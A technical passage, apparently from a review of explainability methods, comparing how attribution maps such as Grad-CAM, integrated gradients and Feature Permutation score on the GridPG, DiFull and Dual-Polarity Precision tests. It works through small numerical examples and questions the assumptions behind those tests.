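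Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the marked regions. The explanations may equally have failed to find the evidence, or the regions may be too small for the test to register a near miss, and the mask score is the same in all three cases.

### Grids with a known answer

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoid outlines by joining four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid. In the grid pointing game (GridPG), the score for a class is

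positive attribution inside its photograph ÷ positive attribution in the whole grid.

Spreading attribution evenly gives a score of 0.25. If the network uses snow to recognise the wolf, attribution on the snow counts as correct because it is in the same photograph as the wolf. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, so that each should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

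GridPG can count a correct attribution as an error when photographs of different classes share features. For example, if two photographs show dogs of different breeds, one dog may contribute to the other's class score. DiFull is a stricter test that removes this possibility. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head. The other three photographs therefore can't influence the score, so any attribution outside the right cell must be wrong.

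For DiFull, Rao and colleagues placed two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Only one of them feeds the score under explanation, but Grad-CAM marked both. Its pooling of gradients is responsible, as a channel with two positions shows:

| | Connected dog | Disconnected dog |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (mean gradient 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation–gradient product | 1 | 0 |

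LayerCAM avoids the error because it does not pool gradients. Rao and colleagues did not test AGF, but its map M would avoid the error for the same reason. AGF's factorised activations would be at risk, since the factorisation gives the same output to any two positions with the same activations. The gate could reduce the error at the disconnected dog without removing it.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input did almost perfectly on DiFull, which was nearly guaranteed because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero. But both did poorly on GridPG at the image level, where positive attributions were nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it.

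Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from the layer where researchers apply it. Many comparisons, including AGF's, apply Grad-CAM at a late layer and integrated gradients at the input image, so Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network while integrated gradients explains all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the final convolutional layer, the two methods located the right photograph about equally well.

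### Signs of pixels and signs of regions

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring an attribution map after computing it can separate its positive and negative values into different regions. On VGG-11, integrated gradients computed at the input image and smoothed with a wide Gaussian blur scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM at the final layer. With gradient times input, as the blur grew wider, positive values gathered in the correct photograph and negative values outside it.

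Averaging can do this when the signs are noisy for single pixels but correct on average over a region. Suppose the correct photograph has the attributions +5, −4, +6 and −5 and its neighbour has −5, +4, −6 and +5. The correct photograph contains 11 of the 20 units of positive attribution, or 55 per cent, when chance would give 50 per cent. Blurring within each photograph replaces these values with their averages, +0.5 and −0.5, so all the positive attribution is then in the correct photograph.

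However, blurring removes detail. The widest blur spanned 257 pixels, more than the width of a photograph in the grid, so the blurred attributions can support claims about a photograph or a large object but not about a small feature such as an ear. On DiFull, blurring slightly lowered the scores because some attribution leaked into neighbouring cells.

Blurring also failed to help gradient times input on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues trace this to batch normalisation, which recentres a layer's inputs around zero. A contribution is an input times a weight, so changing the input's sign changes the contribution's sign, and the bias changes to compensate. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-11 produced the same failure. Integrated gradients still improved on ResNet-18, so the sign of a region's attribution can be meaningful in one method but close to arbitrary in another.

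### Dual-Polarity Precision

The sign test that Cedro and Chlebus proposed in May 2026 is called Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP). Its formula is

DPP = ½ · (positive attribution inside ÷ all positive attribution + negative attribution outside ÷ all negative attribution).

DPP uses the absolute values of the negative part. Suppose a map's positive values total 6 inside the outline and 2 outside, and its negative values total −1 inside and −3 outside. The positive part scores 6/8 and the negative part scores 3/4, so DPP is 0.75.

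Signs scattered at random give a score of about 0.5, whatever the object's size. If the outline covers 30 per cent of the image, about 30 per cent of the positive attribution falls inside it and about 70 per cent of the negative attribution falls outside it, which averages to 0.5.

Positive-only maps need a different reading. Their negative part scores zero, so they can't exceed 0.5, and a Grad-CAM map that lies entirely on the object gets the same score as random signs. Cedro and Chlebus give the chance level for such maps as 0, but by their formula it is half the share of the image that the outline covers. The correction makes Grad-CAM look much less impressive:

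| Images | Average share covered by the outline (%) | Chance level, positive-only map | Grad-CAM, 11 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7 | 0.149 | 0.155 to 0.225 |
| COVID X-rays | 18.1 | 0.091 | 0.097 to 0.149 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 1.4 | 0.007 | 0.007 to 0.010 |

Cedro and Chlebus scored 600 images for each combination of network, dataset and method. The scores for integrated gradients were close to 0.5 in all 33 combinations of network and dataset. Neither larger networks nor pretrained ones did better.

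Only Feature Permutation clearly exceeded 0.5. It exchanges 16-by-16-pixel patches between images and measures how much the network's performance changes. On the COVID X-rays, it scored between 0.51 and 0.61 for the networks that had finished training properly. It scored between 0.45 and 0.51 on the pet images and stayed near 0.5 on the collapsed-lung X-rays.

A score of 0.5 doesn't prove that the signs of integrated gradients are meaningless. In the example with two photographs, blurring raises DPP from 0.55 to 1 if the first photograph is the object. Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that smooth maps may have an advantage, but they did not blur the integrated gradients maps and rescore them. Doing so would help show whether the signs fail at single pixels or across whole regions.

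### Should counter-evidence lie outside the object?

DPP also assumes that negative values belong outside the object. In the earlier linear score, the snow contributes +6 and the wolf contributes −4 and +1. These contributions are exactly right, but only 1 of the 7 units of positive attribution lies on the wolf and none of the negative attribution lies outside it, so DPP is 0.07, far below chance.

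The assumption is plausible when a picture contains objects from two competing classes, such as a cat and a dog, because much of the evidence against "cat" should lie on the dog. It is also plausible for some medical images, where healthy-looking tissue outside the marked infection can count against the disease. This may be why Feature Permutation exceeded chance on the COVID X-rays, although it did not on the collapsed-lung images.

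The assumption that negative values belong outside the object's outline is much less plausible for a single animal. The networks in the pet test classified images into two classes. If a cat's long muzzle lowers a network's confidence in "cat", the evidence against "cat" is on the animal itself, and the lawn behind it may count for neither class. A correct directional map would then have negative values inside the outline, and DPP would count them as errors.

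DPP is therefore a suitable test for AGF, which gives negative values to everything outside the class region, but nobody has yet reported AGF's score. For methods whose signs show whether a region raises or lowers the class score, a more direct test is to replace a whole negative region with the explanation's reference value and measure whether the score rises. Pandey and colleagues did something similar with time series. This test would not suit RAP or AGF, because their negative values do not show that a region lowers the score.
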